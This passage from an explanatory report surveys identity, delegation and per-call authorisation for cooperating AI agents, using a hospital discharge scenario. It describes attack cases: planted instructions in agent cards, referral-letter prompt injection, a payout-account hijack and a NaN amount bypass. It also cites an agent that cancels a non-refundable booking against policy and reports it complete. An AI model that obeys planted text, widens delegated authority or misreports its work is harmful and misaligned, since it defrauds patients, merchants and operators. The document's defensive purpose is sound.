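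Lotfi and colleagues also built formal models of these three weaknesses. An automated checker found a violation in each model with A2A's existing protections in place, and the proposed fixes removed it. The team did not attack any deployed product, so the results show what the specification permits, not how many systems are exposed. For example, a developer can check who owns a context even though the specification does not require it. The researchers reported the lost identities and ownerless contexts to A2A's maintainers and are working with the protocol's steering committee on changes.

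### Signed cards and false claims

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports a search of 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards, which found 310 valid ones. Two annotators judged 27 of them suspicious and one malicious. The description on one live card said its agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain financial tools. A person would read this as advertising, but a coordinating agent's model might take it as an instruction when choosing an agent.

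The annotators read the cards but did not test the agents behind them. They judged 282 cards benign, but those agents may not have the skills they advertise. A search of public domains also misses cards that organisations keep on internal networks.

A2A allows publishers to sign their cards but does not require it. A valid signature shows who published a card and that nobody has altered it since. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims or planted instructions. An attacker can register a domain and sign a false card with their own key. Signing is more useful when the hospital already knows it wants the insurer's card and has the insurer's public key. It can then reject a card that a stranger publishes in the insurer's name. It can also detect a card that an attacker has substituted on the insurer's own website, unless the attacker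 has the signing key.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tried screening each card's text with a separate model. Nine models given the same instructions caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of 260 artificial bad cards. On the live cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 untrustworthy ones and 5.0% of the benign ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also 45.7% of the benign ones. Screening could help with unfamiliar agents, but a hospital that works with a few known insurers can avoid much of the problem by keeping its own list of approved agents and their keys. A2A allows this because operators decide where their agents look for cards.

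### From a running program to a signed request

The main remedy for impersonation is to give each agent a *workload identity*, a cryptographic identity for one running piece of software. Kasselman and colleagues treat agents as workloads, so that operators can use technology they already have for other programs. In SPIFFE, a widely deployed scheme, the identifier consists of an organisation's trust domain and a path, such as the hospital's domain followed by "pharmacy-agent". To prove that the identifier is its own, the agent also needs a key that nobody else has.

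Before issuing a credential, the identity system gathers evidence about the program and its surroundings, such as which machine it is running on, who deployed it, and whether its code matches an approved version. This is called *attestation*. Kasselman and colleagues discuss it as part of the broader topic of posture assessment, and recommend several independent kinds of evidence where the risk is high. An agent that gets its credential this way does not need a permanent password in its settings file, where an attacker might find it.

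If the evidence satisfies the hospital's policy, the agent receives a certificate that links its identifier to a public key. The agent keeps the matching private key. The certificate expires after a short time, and the system repeats its checks before renewing it. An attacker who copies the private key can use it only until the certificate expires, unless they can also obtain a new certificate.

The agent can then use its certificate to open a connection. TLS, the technology that protects websites, usually requires only the server to present a certificate. *Mutual TLS* requires both sides to present one and prove they hold the matching private key. The pharmacy agent can therefore take the caller's name from the certificate and ignore any name in the message. This works well for a direct connection, but many organisations route traffic through gateways that close one secure connection and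 open another. The pharmacy agent would then authenticate the gateway, not the agent that wrote the request.

Signing the request itself solves this. Let $m$ be the request, $r$ the intended recipient, $t$ the expiry time and $n$ a *nonce*, a value that the sender uses only once. The sender uses its private key $k$ to calculate

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(H(m), r, t, n),$$

where $H(m)$ is a short digest of the request. The recipient checks the signature with the sender's public key and calculates the digest again from the message it received. If somebody has changed the dose in a medication order, the digests will not match. The recipient also confirms that the request was meant for it and has not expired.

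The nonce protects against *replay*, in which an attacker records a valid request and sends it again. The pharmacy agent stores each nonce until its request expires, and refuses any request that repeats a stored nonce. Otherwise, a valid order for one dose could produce a second.

Implementers have to check what a signature covers. Kasselman and colleagues warn that in one signing scheme for web requests, the "request target" field includes the path but not the server's name. Unless the sender also signs the server's name, the signature alone does not show which server the request was for.

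A *sender-constrained token* carries an agent's permissions but works only for a party that also proves it holds a particular key. The service that issues the token records a fingerprint of the agent's public key in it. The agent then proves that it holds the matching private key, either through mutual TLS or by signing a short proof under the DPoP standard. An attacker who finds the token in a log cannot provide this proof. Operators have to choose this protection deliberately, because one of SPIFFE's credential formats is a bearer credential, which works for anyone who holds it.

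| False acceptance | Check that stops it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A false sender name or copied display name | The recipient takes the name from a verified certificate or signature | A genuine agent passes on a false claim about its user |
| A stolen bearer token | The token works only with the agent's private key | The attacker steals the private key as well |
| A copy of an earlier request | The recipient checks the nonce and expiry time | Two servers accept the same nonce because they do not share records |
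| An agent using a clinician's account | The token identifies the agent and the clinician separately | The agent follows a planted instruction under its own name |
| False skills on an agent card | An independent party attests to the skill | The agent changes after the assessment |

These protections depend on the security of the machine that runs the agent. An attacker who controls it may be able to read the private key from memory and then sign requests, open mutual TLS connections and use the agent's sender-constrained tokens. Recipients would see a valid identity each time. Special hardware can store the key so that it can't be copied and used elsewhere, but the attacker could still use the hardware to sign requests for as long as they controlled the machine. Kasselman and colleagues recommend such hardware where it is available but do not require it.

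Short-lived certificates limit the damage an attacker can do only if the attacker fails the next attestation. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes checking an agent's identity at every critical operation, along with claims such as the signature of its current code and model. These checks could expose a change to the agent sooner than a check at renewal, provided the attacker cannot falsify the evidence.

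Prompt injection works without changing the agent's machine, code or key, so a records agent that obeys a planted instruction can still sign the resulting request.

### The IETF draft

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues combines existing and emerging standards instead of creating a new protocol. They work for companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. In the July 2026 version, they tell implementers to give every agent exactly one identifier and to prefer short-lived credentials to fixed keys.

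WIMSE, the IETF working group on workload identity, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. At the time of the group's July meeting, the chairs had not yet called for adoption because they wanted to finish other documents first, according to the meeting slides, *WIMSE Welcome and Chair Updates*. The IETF's status page, last updated on 9 September, lists the replacement as draft-ietf-wimse-aims (AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System). The text is not yet a standard and may change substantially.

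Some of the standards it relies on are also unfinished. In July, the group's document on workload credentials was in its final round of comments, while those on mutual TLS and proof tokens were still working drafts. Otsuka and colleagues noted in April that the agent draft had unfinished security sections. The July version's security considerations section has only two paragraphs, which mainly refer readers to the specifications that the draft combines. Other parts of the draft address risks such as replay and stolen tokens, but there is little analysis of how the combined system could fail.

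### What an agent's identity should name

Cryptography can show that a caller holds a particular identity, but somebody has to decide what that identity refers to. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that this question came up at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. People who work on OAuth have not always clearly distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. An agent's identity could also refer to its model, its instructions or the organisation responsible for it.

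A model's name can't identify an agent, because the records agent and the pharmacy agent may use the same model, as may thousands of agents at other hospitals. The model version is still worth recording, because a hospital may later need to find every request that involved a faulty version. But if the model runs on the vendor's computers, the hospital may have to rely on the vendor to report the version correctly. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, provides no cryptographic proof that the deployed model matches the description.

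The *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, gives more detail about the agent's role. A digest of this prompt could reveal that someone had rewritten the pharmacy agent's instructions. But the digest would also change with every legitimate edit, so it would make a poor permanent identifier. It would stay the same if a referral letter redirected the agent, because the letter enters the model's input separately from the system prompt.

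Staff need to identify a running instance of an agent to stop one faulty copy without stopping the others. But an instance may last only a few minutes, so writing new access rules for each one is impractical. Administrators also need to know who is responsible for each instance. NIST argues in an August 2026 post that agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them.

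Kasselman and colleagues want each agent to have a stable identifier and a credential that can carry further attributes. The pharmacy agent's identifier could name the hospital and the agent's role, and its credential could list the code version, model version, prompt digest and running instance. The Coalition for Secure AI instead proposes a short-lived unique identity tied to claims about the agent's current state. This should make it easier to isolate an altered agent, but investigators would have to link many identities to follow the pharmacy agent's work over a month.

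Companies that host many agents for their customers need identifiers that they can create automatically. In *Workload Authorization Grant*, another IETF draft, Carleton (2026) proposes giving each agent an opaque identifier that the platform never reassigns, so a new agent cannot inherit permissions that an administrator forgot to remove from an old one. A later version, co-written by Campbell, covers only agents acting on their own behalf. An agent working for a doctor would need another mechanism to show the doctor's authority.

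There is no agreed list of the other attributes. Booth and colleagues ask the industry which metadata is essential for identifying an agent. According to API Evangelist's *WIMSE*, the WIMSE group's charter covers the identity of running software but excludes static software identity and supply chains, so rules for naming a model version or an approved prompt may have to come from elsewhere.

Every extra attribute also reveals something to the recipient. Flanagan warns that services might use agents' identifiers to connect a person's activities in different places, and notes that a service can sometimes verify an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. The insurer's agent needs proof that the hospital authorised the home-nursing request, but it may not need the doctor's name. However, NIST lists sharing health information among the activities that need *non-repudiation*, meaning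 evidence that prevents a party from later denying what it did. The hospital could meet both needs by sending the insurer an opaque identifier for the request and keeping its own record of the doctor and agent instance behind it.

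## Passing limited authority from one agent to the next

The service that stores the hospital's medication lists can use a verified certificate to establish that the records agent is calling, but not that a doctor asked for a list or whose list she asked for. The task reached the records agent through the coordinating agent, and either agent could have widened it by misreading it or following a planted instruction. Conversely, proof of what the doctor granted does not show who is presenting it now, as Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) point out in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*. The service therefore has to check the caller and the authority separately.

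A *delegation chain* is the sequence that runs from the principal through each agent that passed the task on. Let $S_1$ be the scope that the principal grants to the first agent, and $S_i$ the scope that accompanies the task at hop $i$. Attenuation requires, at every hop,

$$S_{i+1} \subseteq S_i.$$

If every hop follows this rule, the last agent cannot receive a permission the principal did not grant. But if one hop adds a permission, every later hop can pass it on without breaking the rule. In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, the user authorised only reading, so $S_1$ did not contain payment. A check at the hand-over to the finance agent would have found payment in $S_2$ and refused it.

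Using the subset sign assumes that software can compare two scopes. This is easy if a scope is a list of fixed labels or a spending limit, where EUR 100 is narrower than EUR 120. But software cannot work out that "read the medication list" falls within "read the record" unless somebody has recorded that one contains the other. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, note that this ordering of scopes has to come from the agents' field. A hospital needs one for clinical actions, and its insurer may have a different one.

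### Acting as someone and acting on someone's behalf

In OAuth, a program can exchange one token for another at an *authorisation server*, the service that issues tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) sets out the procedure. The records agent sends the server a subject token, which represents the person whose authority it is requesting. It can add an actor token, which represents the party that will act. It can also name the service it will call and the scope it needs.

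The server can issue two kinds of token. One identifies only the doctor, so the recipient treats the agent as though it were the doctor. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, even when the hospital has approved it. The other supports delegation, identifying the doctor in the `sub` field and the agent acting for her in the `act` field. The server cannot issue a delegation token unless the request includes an actor token. The doctor's original token may also have a `may_act` field naming a party that is allowed to act for her, which the server can check before issuing a new token.

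If the records agent passes the task on, the server can place one `act` field inside another. The outermost field names the current agent, and the inner fields name earlier ones. Jones and colleagues treat the inner fields as history only and forbid recipients from using them to decide on access. A medication service that wanted to refuse requests that had passed through an unapproved agent would therefore need other evidence. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard does not define how to preserve and validate the chain of agents over several exchanges. The draft proposes six ways to do so.

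Token exchange allows attenuation but does not require it. The agent can request a narrower scope, but the server's policy determines what the new token permits. A badly configured server could issue a correctly formatted token with a wider scope than the original.

### One token for one transaction

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), an IETF draft, has stricter rules. It describes a signed token that accompanies a single transaction through one *trust domain*, a group of systems under common security controls, such as a hospital's. One service in each domain issues these tokens. It must not grant a wider scope than the original token had, and it must refuse the request if it cannot determine that scope. A transaction token typically lasts minutes or less, and each program passes it on unchanged.

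A program can ask the service for a replacement token. The replacement may narrow the scope but not widen it, and it must keep the same principal, transaction number and trust domain. Tulshibagwale and colleagues advise caution because frequent replacement could defeat the purpose of a token whose contents are supposed to stay fixed.

Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, makes replacement routine. Under this proposed extension, each agent that receives a token should get a replacement before it calls anything further, so that the token always names the agent currently at work. The invented tokens below follow Raut's format, without the times and some other required fields. The doctor has asked the coordinating agent to arrange the discharge, and the records agent receives this token with its task:

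```json
{
  "txn": "discharge-4417",
  "sub": "doctor-208",
  "aud": "hospital.example",
  "scope": "stay.read medicines.read",
  "act": { "sub": "coordinating-agent" },
  "tctx": { "patient": "p-5530" },
  "agentic_ctx": {
    "current_actor": "coordinating-agent",
    "originator": "coordinating-agent",
    "chain_metadata": { "hop_count": 1 }
  }
}
```

To fetch the medication list, the records agent gets a replacement and sends it to the medication service:

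```json
{
  "txn": "discharge-4417",
  "sub": "doctor-208",
  "aud": "hospital.example",
  "scope": "medicines.read",
  "act": { "sub": "coordinating-agent" },
  "tctx": { "patient": "p-5530" },
  "agentic_ctx": {
    "current_actor": "records-agent",
    "originator": "coordinating-agent",
    "chain_metadata": { "hop_count": 2 }
  }
}
```

The scope has shrunk from two permissions to one, so an attacker who controls the medication service cannot use this token to read about the patient's stay. The patient's number has not changed. If a line in a referral letter leads the records agent to look up a second patient's medicines, the medication service can refuse because the numbers do not match. A check on the doctor's own rights would allow the request if the doctor treats both patients.

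The coordinating agent carries permission to read about the stay, although the hospital does not let it read any chart. This is safe only if recipients also check what the caller itself may do. If $P_a$ is the set of permissions that the hospital gives agent $a$, then the agent's usable authority at hop $i$ is

$$S_i \cap P_a.$$

That intersection gives the coordinating agent no chart access. The records agent's own permissions cover every chart, but the token limits it to one patient. Recipients must therefore identify the caller by its certificate or signature, and Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid using a transaction token to do this. They also acknowledge that the token does not resist replay, so anyone with a copy could use it with a recipient that accepted it without identifying the caller.

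Raut's format uses the `act` field differently from token exchange, where the outermost `act` identifies the current agent. In Raut's format, `act` always identifies the first agent, and `current_actor` identifies the one making the call. Software written for the older convention would therefore attribute the second request to the coordinating agent. The hop count can also be too low, because an agent that forwards its token without replacing it does not increase the count.

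Raut also proposes an optional assurance level that cannot rise as a request passes along the chain. If a poorly vetted outside agent sends a request through a well-vetted hospital agent, the token keeps the lower rating.

By August 2026, the IETF's OAuth group had reached consensus on the basic draft and planned to submit it for approval in December. Raut's extension was an individual proposal, and its May version was due to expire on 23 November 2026.

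### Restrictions that the holder can add

With transaction tokens, an agent has to contact a central service each time it wants a narrower token. Macaroons and Biscuit tokens let the holder add a restriction without contacting anyone.

Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons in 2014. The issuer has a secret key $K$ and gives the token an identifier $m$. It then calculates a tag with HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can calculate without the key. Each restriction $c$, such as "patient p-5530 only" or "until 14:30", produces a new tag, with the previous tag as the key:

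$$t_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(m), \qquad t_{i+1} = \mathrm{HMAC}_{t_i}(c_{i+1}).$$

The holder passes on the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the latest tag. The next agent can add a restriction by using that tag as the key to calculate a new tag. To remove a restriction, it would need an earlier tag, which it cannot calculate from the latest. The service that receives the token starts from $K$, recalculates every tag, and checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

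An agent that adds a restriction can keep its own, wider token. The rule limits what that agent hands over, so it protects against the agents further down the chain.

Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that every verifier of a macaroon needs the secret key and could use it to forge tokens. A hospital might accept this risk among its own services, but an insurer that could check the hospital's macaroons could also create them.

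Biscuit tokens avoid this by using public-key signatures. A token consists of blocks, and a holder can add a block but cannot alter earlier ones. A verifier needs only public keys, which do not let it create signatures. Prakash builds an agent protocol on this format. In the first block, the principal or a system acting for it sets the scope, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of hand-overs. Each agent then signs a block that names the next agent, narrows the scope and states the purpose of the hand-over. Verification fails if a block widens any permission.

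In Prakash's tests, each hand-over added 340 to 380 bytes, and verification took less than a millisecond even with five hand-overs. The implementation rejected all 600 attack attempts, which came from six categories that Prakash chose.

In South's view, the choice between central exchange and offline restriction depends on how an organisation is set up. A central server keeps policy in one place and makes access easier to withdraw, but every exchange adds a delay. Offline restriction suits looser networks of agents, though it makes access much harder to withdraw.

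### The reimbursement experiment

Donno and colleagues tested a chain with good authentication but incomplete attenuation. They built a medical reimbursement workflow over A2A with invented patient data. A client starts the request and a patient agent creates the authorisation, which specifies a maximum amount, a beneficiary, the insurance coverage, a treatment and a permitted action. A hospital agent validates the claim and forwards it to an insurer's agent, which decides on payment.

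The researchers ran this workflow in four configurations, each adding a layer of protection to the one before.

| Configuration | What it adds | Median processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing beyond the ordinary A2A workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | Signed information about the current caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the original authorisation, sent down the whole chain | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
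| C3 | A new signature on each request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The evidence in C2 contains a digest of the authorisation, the delegation path, an expiry time and a nonce. An HMAC protects this evidence, and every component that creates or checks it shares the same secret key. The signature in C3 uses a private key that only the sending agent holds. C2 therefore addresses the authority behind the request, while C3 addresses who sent it and whether anyone has altered it.

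The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including a false sender, changed request text, changes to each of the five authorisation fields, an extra agent in the path, a different destination, expired evidence and two kinds of replay. The replay tests show why the two layers need separate nonces. An agent can write and sign a new request that reuses an old authorisation, and a check on the request's nonce alone would accept it.

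The attack that passed added permission to approve the reimbursement to the scope that the patient agent gave the hospital agent. The path check confirmed that the right agents appeared in the right order and that the path ended at the insurer. It did not compare one scope with the next. In the notation used above, if $D$ is the delegation path, then

$$\mathrm{VerifyPath}(D) = 1 \;\not\Rightarrow\; S_{i+1} \subseteq S_i.$$

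Donno and colleagues ran this test on the path check alone. In the complete system, an attacker without the shared key could not have changed the scope unnoticed, because the HMAC would no longer match.

In a separate experiment, the attacker had that key. The hospital agent held it legitimately because it needed the key to add its own entry to the delegation path. The agent changed the maximum amount from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000, recalculated the digest of the authorisation, added its entry and produced a new HMAC. It then signed the request with its own private key. The request passed every check, including those in the insurer's application.

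None of the cryptography had failed. The HMAC showed that someone with the shared key had produced the evidence, and the hospital agent had that key. The patient agent had signed some information at the start, which the insurer's agent verified. That information identified the patient, the claim and the coverage, and included the plan and consent status, but the maximum amount was in the separate authorisation, which only the shared key protected.

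The patient agent could have prevented the change by signing the authorisation itself. Changing EUR 120 to EUR 9,000 would have invalidated the signature, and the hospital agent could not have made a new one without the patient agent's private key. The signature should also cover the claim number, the expiry time and a nonce, or the hospital agent could attach an old authorisation to a new claim. If the hospital agent needed to lower the amount, it could add its own signed statement, and the insurer's agent would apply the lower limit.

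Donno and colleagues recommend signatures of this kind, or tokens whose scope an intermediary can only narrow, but they tested neither. Even with signatures, the scopes would need to be compared, because a patient agent that signed a wider scope than it had received would produce a valid signature.

The added time looks small next to the seconds that a language model may need to answer. The slowest 5% of runs in the full configuration took more than 13.2 ms. But these times exclude the network and any storage, and the four agents and their path were fixed in advance. The system kept used nonces in memory and lost them on restart, and the researchers did not test two copies of a request arriving at the same moment. They repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the system rejected all 500 attempts. Because the checks are deterministic, these repetitions show consistent behaviour but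 do not estimate how often the system would catch an unfamiliar attack. None of the attacks used prompt injection to get the patient agent to sign a false amount.

### Signed mandates for payments

Payment systems face the same problem as the insurer's agent. South notes that online commerce largely assumes that a person consents at the moment of purchase, and an agent removes that step. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, replaces it with *mandates*, signed statements of what the user has authorised. In its first version, a user who is present signs a mandate for a specific basket of goods and price. A user who wants the agent to buy later signs a mandate with conditions, such as a description of the goods and a maximum price.

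The mandate provides the kind of signature that was missing in the reimbursement experiment. The shopping agent passes the user's signed terms to the merchant but cannot raise the price limit without invalidating the signature, so the merchant does not have to trust the agent's account of what the user wanted.

Payments also have an advantage over clinical work, because software can compare prices. But a price limit isn't enough without a limit on the number of uses. An agent with a reusable mandate for purchases of up to EUR 120 each could spend EUR 1,200 in ten purchases without exceeding the limit. The recipient has to record that the user's authority has been used up, much as Donno and colleagues' insurer agent records each authorisation's nonce.

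For high-risk interfaces such as bank transfers, South points to FAPI, a stricter profile of OAuth from the OpenID Foundation. FAPI requires sender-constrained tokens and records of consent. A mandate fixes the terms of a purchase, so a bank might need both FAPI and mandates.

### Withdrawing authority

If the patient develops a fever and the doctor cancels the discharge, the coordinating agent's access ends. But the records and pharmacy agents already have their own tokens, which may continue to work under token exchange. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange is a single event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. An organisation can notify other systems when a token is revoked, but it has to build the mechanism itself.

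South calls revocation in delegation chains largely unsolved, and considers it hardest with tokens that agents restrict offline. The issuer may not know how many narrower copies exist or which agents hold them. One remedy is the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a protocol systems use to notify each other of security events. The hospital's identity service could use it to announce that the doctor had withdrawn her approval, but the withdrawal would take effect only at services that receive the announcement and act on it.

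Short lifetimes limit the damage when an announcement does not arrive, though replacement tokens can extend them. The draft on transaction tokens lets a replacement outlast the token it replaces, if the issuing service's policy allows this. Suppose that each token lasts for a time $L$ and the service permits $r$ replacements, each with a full new lifetime. An agent that requests each replacement just before expiry can then keep working for almost

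$$(r+1)L$$

after the first token's issue. With five-minute tokens and three replacements, that is nearly 20 minutes. Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend limiting the number of replacements for this reason. The service may also check whether somebody has revoked the original access token, but the draft leaves this optional.

South suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows as well as how long it lasts, because an agent can do a lot in five minutes. A records agent that needs one medication list could get a token for one read. If revocation came late, the token would allow at most one more read.

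Ibrahim and Li keep delegations in a live graph instead of relying on what a token contained when it was issued. The graph records who has delegated to whom, which sessions are active and where each resource belongs. Before an agent opens a document, the system looks for a path that leads back to a user with permission to see it. In their example, a user delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent loses access as soon as the hour ends or somebody removes its session from the relevant scope. Removing the doctor's delegation would cut off every agent whose only path led back through it. The hospital would have to keep the graph accurate and available for every check, and an insurer outside the hospital's trust domain might not be able to consult it.

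None of these methods reverses an action. If the pharmacy has already released the medicines, cancelling the agent's token does not bring them back.

### Authority that crosses organisations

A transaction token is valid only within its own trust domain, so the insurer should reject the hospital's. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how to cross the boundary. For the home-nursing request, the coordinating agent would follow these steps:

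1. It sends its token to the hospital's authorisation server and asks for a grant addressed to the insurer's server.
2. The hospital's server checks that the requested scope is no wider than the token's, and returns a signed grant.
3. The agent presents the grant to the insurer's server, which verifies the signature with the hospital's public key.
4. The insurer's server issues an access token under its own rules, and the agent uses it to send the request.

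When the hospital's server writes the grant, it can translate the doctor's internal identifier into one that the insurer recognises, or omit details that the insurer does not need. Both sides must agree on what the remaining terms mean, and the draft does not define a format for them. If the hospital takes "two weeks of home nursing" to mean a daily visit and the insurer takes it to mean round-the-clock care, checking the signature will not reveal the difference.

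Letting the hospital's server rewrite information also requires a lot of trust in that server. The insurer can verify that the hospital issued the grant, but not that the patient or doctor agreed to its terms. If a patient's agent had authorised EUR 120 and the hospital's server wrote EUR 9,000 in the grant, the insurer would be in the same position as in the reimbursement experiment. To detect the change, it would need the patient agent's signed authorisation along with the grant.

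The grant is a bearer token, so Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest making it short-lived and single-use. They also advise that the insurer's server not issue *refresh tokens*, which a client can exchange for new access tokens. With a refresh token, the coordinating agent could still reach the insurer's systems after the hospital had revoked its access.

The procedure repeats at each further boundary, such as the one between the insurer and a nursing agency. As of August 2026, the draft had passed the IETF's review and was waiting for final editing before publication as a proposed standard.

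### Tasks that scopes cannot describe

All of these mechanisms need a defined scope, and the instruction "get her home today" does not specify one. Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents are fixed, while agents can devise actions that nobody listed when defining the scope. If the hospital grants too little, the agent will have to stop and ask for more. If it grants too much, attenuation will not correct the mistake, because it only prevents permissions from growing, and an excessive permission can still pass down the whole chain.

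They propose limiting the resources an agent can reach instead of listing everything it may do. For the discharge, the limit could be this patient's record. The records agent could then look up last year's kidney results even if nobody had foreseen the need, but it could not open another patient's chart. This works better for reading than for writing, because a pharmacy agent that may edit this patient's draft prescription can still enter the wrong dose.

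South proposes that a model translate the user's instruction into formal rules, which ordinary software then enforces. The agent would stay within the rules even if it later misread the instruction. But the user approves the original sentence, so a mistake in the translation becomes part of the limit. If the translating model reads a referral letter along with the doctor's request, an attacker's instruction hidden in the letter could widen the scope before the first hand-over, and every later check would enforce that wider scope.

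The hospital could show the doctor the translated rules, but South warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to accept them by reflex. For common tasks, the hospital could instead prepare a fixed set of permissions that clinicians and engineers have reviewed. The doctor would select "discharge" and the patient on a form, and the issuing service would fill in the scope without interpreting any free text. Because the set has to cover most discharges, it will usually allow more than a particular patient needs. For example, the pharmacy agent would have permission to draft a prescription even when the patient is going home without medicines.

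## Checking each request outside the language model

A token that limits the pharmacy agent to one patient's draft prescription has no effect unless some component reads it and refuses requests that go beyond it. Security engineers call this component a *policy enforcement point*. It sits between the agent and the resources the agent requests, and it allows or refuses each request before it reaches them. In larger systems, a separate service often decides whether to allow the request, and the enforcement point carries out that decision.

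### What the enforcement point checks

Surapani and colleagues describe a request by its chain of principals, operation, target, arguments, delegated scope, time and session, and evidence of where the content behind it came from. When the records agent asks for a medication list, the enforcement point takes the agent's name from its certificate, and the doctor, patient and scope from the token. It reads the operation and the patient number from the request. It ignores any explanation the agent gives for the request, because a planted instruction could have produced that explanation.

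In simplified form, let $o$ be the operation, $x$ its arguments and $t$ the time. With $S_i$ as the delegated scope and $P_a$ as the agent's own permissions, the rule is

$$\text{allow} \iff o \in S_i \cap P_a \;\wedge\; x \in X \;\wedge\; t < T.$$

Here $X$ is the set of argument values the delegation permits, and $T$ is the time the authority ends. For the medication list, $X$ contains one patient number. A few lines of ordinary code can evaluate all three conditions.

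The alternative is to write the rules into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes how this fails in simulated customer service. An agent cancels a reservation that is non-refundable under company policy. The booking tool accepts any well-formed call, so the cancellation goes through without an error, and the agent may report the task as complete.

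Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions and would use it as a first filter. But a trained model follows the rules only with some probability, nobody can verify its behaviour on every possible input, and it leaves no record of a policy decision. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi observe that a model that controls access will grant it to an attacker who hijacks the model.

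*SOCpilot* (2026) checks a model's proposed responses to security incidents with a rule engine rather than a second model, whose answers would also vary. The engine applies the same rules in every run, even after a vendor changes the underlying model, and records which rule a proposal broke. Fixed rules also take little compute. In 250 simulated tasks, *NOMOS* (2026) compared a gate made of fixed rules with a model that verified every state-changing action. Task success did not differ significantly, but the verifier needed 347 model calls, while the gate needed none and took about 3 microseconds per decision.

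An organisation can put enforcement points in several places. The table condenses the six that Surapani and colleagues compare.

| Position | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name and arguments | Calls that take another route |
| In the software that runs the agents | The task, its steps and the sub-agents | Agents that run on other software |
| Around each tool | The arguments | Side effects hidden inside the tool |
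| At a gateway or tool server | The target and the token's contents | The task, and any influence from outside text |
| At the operating system | Files, programs and network connections | Whether a permitted email suits the task |
| In the service that holds the data | The record and the operation | Often everyone in the chain except the caller |

Checks near the model have more information about the task than checks near the data, but an agent can get around them more easily. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checking requests at several layers. For the medication list, the check in the medication service matters most because every route to the list goes through that service. The check can enforce the limit to one patient only if the token carries that limit all the way to the service.

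### Having a tool and being allowed to make a call

Many agent systems control which tools an agent has and then accept any well-formed call to them. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) calls control over which tools an agent has *capability gating*, and distinguishes it from *per-call authorisation*, which decides whether a particular call, with its values, is allowed. For example, capability gating gives the records agent a tool for fetching medication lists, while per-call authorisation stops it from fetching a second patient's list. A format check cannot replace per-call authorisation, because the second patient's number is as well formed as the first's.

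Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, examined fixed versions of three public code bases: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. All three limited which tools were available, but none checked the values in each call against a policy by default. Stripe's toolkit also relies on keys with restricted permissions, but within those permissions it forwards the amount, customer and currency that the model supplies. The audit did not cover any checks that Stripe's own servers might add.

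To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic scripted a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code carried it out against a mock payment system. A program called ScopeGate refused the same call because the account was not on the merchant's approved list. ScopeGate works through the following checks:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Restricted arguments, such as an account number, must have approved values.
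3. A payment must be a finite amount between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, the request must carry a trusted identifier that helps to prevent a repeated payment.
5. ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any request that causes an error in the checks themselves.

The third check specifies a finite amount because an early version allowed a payment whose amount was NaN, a special value computers use for results that are not numbers. That version checked whether the amount exceeded the ceiling, but every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so the payment passed. The corrected version refuses a payment unless it can confirm that the amount lies within the range.

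After that repair, ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attacks. It also refused all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was told why earlier calls were refused and had 40 attempts to get around the refusals. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test, but ten calls are too few to show that it rarely blocks useful work.

The approved list must come from a source the agent cannot influence. Mellafe Zuvic rules out any policy element that originates in a model's output, even if a model drafted it before the system went live. *NOMOS* departs from this by having a model turn each version of a written policy into the gate's rules once. The risk is different because a model that reads only the hospital's own policy never sees a referral letter. It can still misread the policy, so somebody needs to check the rules before the gate uses them.

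### What common frameworks provide

Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements for agents that pass work to one another. They compare these with MCP's authorisation rules and with the defaults of three frameworks for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. The frameworks' defaults meet none of the eight requirements. The table shows the ratings for MCP.

| Requirement | MCP's authorisation rules |
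|---|---|
| Every hop traces back to a person's grant | Partly |
| Authority only narrows at each hand-over | No |
| A credential works only for its rightful holder | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | Partly |
| Withdrawal of authority reaches the enforcement points | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its delegation chain | No |
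| Something outside the model decides | Partly |

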